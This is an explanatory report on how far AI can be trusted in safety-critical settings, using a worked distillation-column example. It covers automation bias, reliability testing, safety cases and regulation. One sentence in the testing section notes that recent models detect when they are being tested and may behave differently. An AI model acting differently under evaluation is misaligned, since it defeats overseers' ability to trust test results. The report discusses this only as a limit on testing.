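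One reason may be that the AI became anchored too. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system before it gave its own. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. This sometimes happened even though the AI had been instructed to ignore the doctor's answers. A plant that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the operator's diagnosis somewhere the AI system cannot read it. Judging first may still help keep operators in practice and make disagreements visible, but it is no guarantee, since the doctors in the CORA study also judged first.

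Displaying the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed how well human-AI pairs performed. The kind of explanation may matter, though. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists relied on an LLM more appropriately when it gave step-by-step reasoning, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses.

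An outside rating of a model's advice has helped doctors, and may work better than showing them the model's own confidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the researchers had added the errors to ChatGPT's advice themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In practice, different models often make the same mistakes, and a green light could then make doctors trust a wrong answer more.

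An experiment with a simulated process plant gives some support for training people with deliberate AI failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but even they did not check everything. The 20-hour course in Pakistan offered roughly what the second group received. The experiment was small, but it is a reason to test training with deliberate failures on real operators.

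Testing people and AI together shows whether any of these remedies is working, though it does not itself prevent errors. The Ohio State team recommends testing with good, mediocre and poor AI output. A test that used only accurate predictions would have missed the collapse in the nursing students' performance.

### When is a "human in the loop" a real safeguard?

"Human in the loop" means only that a person approves the decision, regardless of how many errors that person catches. Suppose the diagnostic software is wrong on one alarm in 20. If the operator catches a third of its errors, as the doctors did with CORA's, the error rate falls to about one in 30, whereas catching nine in ten lowers it to one in 200.

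The second operator needs evidence that did not come through the software, such as a look through the sight glass. The operator also needs time to look before the column floods, and enough regular practice at diagnosing alarms unaided to recognize a filling column. The company has to let operators overrule the software without blaming them for every needless shutdown, because otherwise agreeing with the software is the safest choice for their careers.

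The plant can measure how often operators catch the software's wrong diagnoses by inserting some into simulator exercises, without telling the crew which are wrong. It should also count the correct diagnoses that operators reject, since a crew that rejected every diagnosis would catch every error but be of little use. If the crew rarely catches wrong diagnoses, the plant should design its automatic shutdown as though the software were making the decision alone.

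## How can an AI system be shown to be reliable enough?

Testing can show that an AI system fails less than once in a few thousand uses, but it cannot show the one-in-a-billion failure rate that aviation requires of its most critical systems. Where testing is not enough, engineers need other kinds of evidence, or they must design the wider system so that the AI does not have to be so reliable.

### Three divided by the number of tests

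Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually rule out any value of *p* that would give the system less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. The largest value that remains satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on no more than 3 ÷ *n* of demands.

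| Claim | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| One failure in 400 demands (the column's automatic shutdown) | 1,200 tests |
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 tests |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A system usually has to be much better than the limit to pass. One that fails once in 4,000 demands, ten times better than a limit of one in 400, would still fail at least one of the 1,200 tests about a quarter of the time. A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 1,200 to about 1,900. If the developer fixes the fault, the earlier tests lose much of their value, because the fix may have introduced a new one.

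Rarely used systems are easier to test. In the earlier example, the column overfills 0.4 times a year, so 1,200 real demands would take 3,000 years. A simulator running one demand a minute would take 20 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) point out that testing flight control software can't be sped up this way, because the software handles ten or more inputs every second.

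A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure. Running several separately written versions and letting them vote doesn't solve the problem. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Experiments can therefore disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot establish it at this level of reliability.

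Littlewood and Strigini (1993) find a similar limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. More confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record, but even a good record provides limited confidence. If a developer's last eight products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, their formula gives the ninth a 90 per cent chance of doing so.

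In a follow-up article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and the test software checks the system's outputs correctly. They also write that how low a failure probability can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence, rejecting a common reading of their earlier paper that nobody can ever demonstrate one below one in 10,000 or 100,000.

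### What driverless miles can show about deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet was 20 per cent safer would take 11 billion miles, which 100 cars driving day and night would need about 500 years to cover.

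They concluded that test driving could not prove a car's safety before its release. Waymo has since passed 271 million driverless miles, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, but mostly while carrying passengers. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, average drivers would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's distance. Even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo was no deadlier than average drivers. With one death, a rate of up to about 1.75 per 100 million miles would remain plausible. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

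The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures to March 2026 show 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 50. If the benchmark is right, so few crashes would be unlikely unless the true reduction were at least about 84 per cent. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but the evidence is indirect. Data from a single city may show very little. Waymo estimates that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the 5.4 million miles it drove in Atlanta. At that rate, a human driver would have about a 30 per cent chance of having none.

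Software updates further divide the evidence between versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found three software versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, a period in which the cars drove an estimated 116 million miles in the four cities studied. If each version drove a third of that distance without a death, its true death rate could still be as high as 7.8 per 100 million miles, several times the human rate. Combining the data from all three versions assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

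### Reliable for whom?

The formula for clean tests also assumes that the tests match real use, that their results are independent and that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Zhao compares how well these assumptions hold for five kinds of system. The table shows part of this comparison.

| System | One trial | How testers recognise a failure | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
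| Coin | One toss | By looking | The way of tossing |
| Safety software | One demand | By comparison with a specification | Software, hardware, plant and mix of demands |
| Image classifier | One image | By comparison with a label, which may be wrong | Model, image processing and users |
| Driverless car | A trip, a scenario or a distance | From vehicle data and expert review | Software, maps, traffic and weather |
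| LLM service | One task, perhaps over several messages | By rules, or by people or models who may disagree | Model, prompt, searchable documents, filters and users |

Zhao argues that an LLM has no single level of reliability, because its failure rate depends on who uses it and for what. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions, and it answered 90.9 per cent of one set correctly and 55.2 per cent of the other. If 90 per cent of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, it would fail about 13 per cent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would fail about 41 per cent of the time.

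Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. An engineer with a week to investigate might consider "I don't know" a good answer, while a crew with ten minutes to decide might find it useless.

An LLM also accepts an unlimited variety of inputs. Zhao cites a study in which changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of a small, older model by up to 76 percentage points. A plant that tests one wording of each alarm would miss such failures. Testing many wordings helps, but the results are not independent. Suppose a plant tests 300 alarm scenarios in 100 wordings each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as about 600 independent ones. If the system passed them all, the plant could claim a failure rate of at most roughly one in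 200, rather than the one in 10,000 that 30,000 independent tests would support. Agents are even harder to test because each action changes the conditions for the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session.

Recent models also often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave once deployed.

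Benchmarks do not show how often a system will fail in use, because their designers usually choose hard questions to expose weaknesses. Zhao separates exposing weaknesses from estimating failure rates. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

Zhao proposes that developers make narrow claims about a fixed version of a service. In an invented example, a company will accept a billing chatbot only if it can be 95 per cent confident that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations. Tests suggest a rate of 1.8 per cent, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9 per cent, so the company does not accept the chatbot. Any important change to the model, the users or the marking method would require a new assessment. Zhao acknowledges that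 nobody has tested the whole approach and that a low average failure rate does not prove safety.

### Asking less of the AI

A plant can reduce the testing it needs by giving the AI adviser a narrower job. If the adviser handles only one column, reads fixed sensor data instead of typed questions and chooses between four diagnoses, engineers can estimate the mix of real cases from plant records. The adviser must also recognise when a case falls outside those limits, and that ability needs separate testing.

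A simple, independent safeguard can reduce the requirement much more. For the column to stay within its limit of one fire in 100,000 years without an automatic shutdown, the operator and the adviser could together fail on at most one overfilling in 4,000. Showing this would take 12,000 tests without a failure. With the modern plant's shutdown, which fails once in 500 demands, they could fail on one overfilling in eight. The UK nuclear industry has long used safeguards in this way. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that its guidelines ruled out claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety software, so meeting a stricter requirement took separate protection.

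A safeguard may also be simple enough to contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show why this helps in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Suppose a complex system fails on one demand in 1,000, and its simple backup has a 1 per cent chance of containing a design fault. The chance that such faults make both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because the chance that the backup contains a fault does not depend on which case arises. Multiplying the failure rates of two fallible checkers would not be valid if both struggle with hard cases. The calculation leaves out hardware failures, such as a broken gauge or valve in the backup, and somebody still has to justify the 1 per cent.

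Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can help justify that figure. Engineers could prove, for instance, that a filter never lets the adviser recommend more feed while either gauge reads above 90 per cent. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Recent AI systems are good at writing proofs, which should reduce the work involved. But a proof about the filter cannot show that the gauges are right, and nobody has a complete specification of a correct diagnosis to check the LLM against.

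Records of the training data can reveal faults that tests miss. For example, they can show that all the overfillings in the data happened during the day, which could teach a classifier to dismiss night alarms. A company that rents a general-purpose LLM usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so it has to rely more on safeguards and its own tests.

Monitoring a system in service is better for detecting deterioration than for proving reliability. Fifty plants like this one would have about 20 overfillings a year in total, so it would take 60 years to observe 1,200. But if an update caused the adviser to fail in one overfilling in ten, there would be an 88 per cent chance of at least one failure within a year.

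### A safety case for the alarm adviser

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the column, the main claim might be that, with the adviser installed, overfilling will cause no more than one fire in 100,000 years. That claim would depend on five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser cannot operate valves or alter the shutdown | Wiring, access controls and a one-way data link | Maintenance staff add a connection later |
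| The shutdown fails on no more than one demand in 500 | Regular tests and a separate gauge | One technician miscalibrates both gauges |
| Operators using the adviser fail on no more than one overfilling in eight | 100 independent simulator runs, some with wrong advice, and no more than six failures | Crews are more alert in a simulator |
| The simulated alarms resemble real ones | Plant records and past accidents | The simulator lacks an important fault |
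| Advice does not cause many new overfillings | The verified filter and a log of all advice | Harmful advice that the filter allows |

The third claim depends on the fourth, which is the weakest because the simulator's designers can include only faults they have thought of. Suppose crews fail on 8 per cent of the simulated alarms, but one real alarm in 20 is of a kind that the simulator lacks, and they fail on all of those. Their overall failure rate would be 12.6 per cent, just over the limit of one in eight. More runs on the same simulator would not reveal this. The company could instead ask engineers from another plant to write new scenarios, or use a more reliable shutdown to allow for the unknown alarms.

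The fifth claim also has little room for error. If operators failed on one overfilling in ten, one extra overfilling every ten years would use up the remaining margin.

Critics object that a team asked to argue that a system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) raises this objection and recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. A strong example is the safety case for a British military aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the seriousness of a fire hazard.

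A team filling in a checklist can show the same bias by assuming the answer. With a written argument, outsiders can at least see which assumptions to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby's (2020) method, *Assurance 2.0*, also requires the writers themselves to search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. For the column, the company could pay a separate team to find an alarm that misleads both the adviser and the crew, and reward the team if it succeeds.

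## What do regulators and operators allow AI to decide?

Most regulators let AI inform people or recommend an action, but not make safety-critical decisions alone. The main exceptions, such as screening for one eye disease and driving in approved areas, are narrow tasks for which developers could collect evidence on how the AI performs by itself. Elsewhere a person must keep authority, though the rules rarely require evidence that this person would catch the AI's mistakes.

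An AI system on the distillation column informs the crew if it summarises the maintenance log, and makes a recommendation if it suggests cutting the feed. If it closes the valve itself, it acts under supervision when an operator is watching and can stop it, and acts alone when nobody is watching.

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar scale. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and Level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. A Level 2 system may carry out some actions itself, but the person monitors it and can take over. EASA's first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, cover only Levels 1 and 2. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and wants to be able to extend the framework to more areas of aviation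 later. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general specifications to particular areas.

The proposal includes learning assurance because nobody can trace a trained network's behaviour back to a list of requirements. Developers instead define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data cover them, and check that the system still performs well on new data. A classifier trained only on daytime overfillings should fail this review, as long as the developers listed time of day as a condition. The human-factors requirements concern whether users can understand the system's output and take over in time.

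In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and to treat AI that is fixed after training differently from AI that keeps learning in service. It also warns against personifying AI, since responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it.

### The FAA's air traffic tool

The FAA has moved faster on AI in air traffic management than in aircraft certification. On 21 September 2026, it began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington's three main airports. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that staff can use it to consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days ahead. The FAA's short guide,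 *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a planning layer alongside existing systems.

FAA staff review SMART's recommendations before they affect air traffic. Specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to adopt them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

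*FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the system. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they said that they had seen no safety evaluations and that some frontline staff had only a few days' notice, or none. They asked how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether the FAA had skipped any safety reviews. They also cited White House rules that class AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before deployment, user training and an independent review of an impact assessment.

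Representative Don Beyer said that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Democrats on the House transportation committee still wanted Congress's audit office to review how the FAA had assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

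On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of the country's en route control centres. This was 50 days after the launch, although the lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA did not answer their questions about testing and training in the announcement, and that House Democrats asked again later that month.

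Three days after the announcement, a communications failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause and blamed ageing equipment. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said a network update had led to the failure. The failure shows why the lawmakers asked what SMART does during an outage, though it is not evidence against SMART.

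The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights by early November, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency rather than safety. Even if none of the 180 changes caused a safety problem, they are too few to rule out a problem in one change out of 60. The figures also leave out the recommendations that managers rejected, which would help show how carefully managers check SMART's recommendations.

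SMART's mistakes should usually cause delays rather than collisions, because it acts long before controllers have to separate aircraft. It could still add to the danger by sending too many flights to a short-staffed facility. The lawmakers bring up automation bias and ask whether controllers can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it. This matters because controllers' authority means less if the traffic has already reached them by the time they can object.

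### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a scale of AI autonomy like EASA's in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). The scale runs from AI that offers insights, through collaboration and supervised operation, to full autonomy, and the Commission expects to review more autonomous uses more closely. In 2024, the Commission and the British and Canadian regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be, and they treat existing nuclear safety practice as the starting point.

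The safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the main responsibility for safety on whoever operates the plant. A company therefore can't pass that responsibility to a software supplier by buying an AI adviser.

The best-known use of AI at a working nuclear plant is document search. In 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric introduced a generative AI tool at Diablo Canyon in California to help staff find technical records. The tool does not control the reactor, and engineers normally have time to check what they find, but it still carries some risk. If a search returned an outdated maintenance procedure, staff who followed it could leave a gauge wrongly isolated, and the error might stay hidden until a crew needed that gauge.

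### Process plants, machinery and cars

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) takes a more detailed approach. It sorts AI technologies into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply the existing safety standards in full.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but known additional methods can fill the gaps.
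- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small classifier that chooses between four diagnoses might qualify for Class II, while an LLM that decides whether to shut down the column would probably fall into Class III.

TR 5469 also sorts uses by how far the AI can affect a safety function. An AI that recommends a diagnosis does not operate the shutdown, but it can still mislead the operator, who is one of the plant's layers of protection. Wiring the AI separately from the shutdown does not remove that influence. TR 5469 contains only guidance, and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

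From January 2027, EU law will require an outside body to assess any machine safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

A car can't drive itself if its AI only gives advice. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) therefore covers AI that carries out safety-related functions in vehicles, including how to set safety requirements for it, choose its data, argue that it is safe and monitor it on the road. The document supplements the car industry's existing safety standards. Even if a company follows it, public authorities decide whether the company may run driverless cars. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

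### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most analyse images or other measurements for a clinician. In 2018, however, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and decides, without a specialist, whether to refer the patient. In a trial with 900 participants, the device detected 87 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those without it.

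A 13 per cent miss rate would be unacceptable in a chemical plant's automatic shutdown system, but it can be acceptable in screening for diabetic eye disease because the disease usually develops slowly, patients can be tested again, and many people with diabetes would otherwise not be examined.

Updates complicate approval based on testing. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what harm they could do. For instance, a company might plan to retrain its model on images from a new scanner and release the update only if the model still detects at least a set share of cancers. The company needs no new application if it keeps to the plan, but the plan cannot cover changes the company did not foresee.

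American law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The dermatology system CORA showed its sources, which let doctors check its recommendations, but they did not always check well.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply, and AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's list of stand-alone uses does not include chemical plants, although an AI safety component in pressure equipment could qualify as high-risk. Lawmakers left the details for aviation to separate rules, and EASA's proposal is a first step towards them.

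The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but sets no maximum failure rate. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues with a simulated process plant suggested that awareness alone is a weak protection. The Act is stricter about identifying people by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

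These duties are not yet in force. Lawmakers amended the timetable in 2026, and the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The drawback is that systems can go into service before those dates without meeting the Act's oversight requirements.

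### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only the final decision and included no means of verification. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 had already gone further, promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

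The difference matters because AI could shape a decision long before anyone makes it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams warns that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. Williams doubts that control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has left them so little time to decide that they must rely on it to keep up. Williams calls for all nuclear-armed states to hold fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. These reviews would now have to cover AI, including commercial systems whose makers generally do not understand nuclear operations.

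In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false. His decision is a good argument for keeping people involved, but he had reasons that did not come from the satellite. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the warning. An officer whose satellite data, radar summary and intelligence briefing had all passed through the same AI system would have had fewer independent reasons to doubt a false warning.

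### What the rules have in common

| Field | Furthest role for AI described above | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic planning | Recommends | Managers, with controllers separating aircraft |
| European aviation (proposed) | Acts under supervision | The pilot or other user |
| Nuclear plants | Informs | The plant's staff |
| Process plants | Recommends | Operators, backed by an automatic shutdown |
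| US medicine | Acts alone in narrow tests | Usually a clinician |
| Driverless taxis | Acts alone in approved areas | The company's software |
| Nuclear weapons | Informs | National leaders |

Regulators and operators give AI less freedom where one irreversible error could kill many people. But some safety rules favour machines over people. The IAEA requires nuclear plants to automate safety actions that are needed too quickly for operators to take them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite its collision-warning system's alert to climb. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

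Those machines follow rules that engineers wrote and can check. Regulators trust them because there is evidence of how they behave, and for the same reason allow AI to run a narrow retina test but don't allow an LLM to run a reactor. Regulators should judge human supervisors by evidence too. The chemical industry already does this when it assumes that an operator will fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten, but the AI Act sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch.

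Experiments give little reason to assume that people stop a high share of wrong decisions. Doctors corrected only about a third of CORA's errors, and half of the Halden crews failed when their instruments misled them. Human authority is still useful for assigning responsibility and handling cases that nobody planned for. But a regulator who counts a person's approval as a safeguard needs to know how often that person stops a wrong decision.

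### Strict limits and their cost

The first arguments for strict limits are that LLMs are difficult to test to the failure rates that the most critical systems require, and that one flaw could affect every plant using the same model. Regulators can also relax a strict limit later, while a loose one could lead to irreversible harm, such as an explosion, or leave operators without the skills to take the work back.

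Critics of such caution reply that refusing AI leaves existing human errors in place. Suppose 100 older plants each average 0.004 fires a year, and installing an AI adviser that halves the operators' failures would reduce this to 0.002. A five-year delay would then result in 100 × 5 × 0.002 = 1 additional fire on average.

The adviser might instead increase operators' failures, for example because they stop checking the gauges. If it doubled the failures, installing it everywhere for five years would cause two more fires. On these numbers, installing it immediately is better only if it is more than twice as likely to halve the failures as to double them.

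Before a regulator decides whether to allow the adviser, the plants could run it silently, recording its diagnoses without showing them to the crews. Together, the 100 plants would have about 40 overfillings a year. After a year, engineers could compare the adviser's misses with the operators' and see how often both failed together, without exposing any crew to bad advice. Engineers would still need simulator trials to find out what operators do when they can see the adviser's diagnosis.
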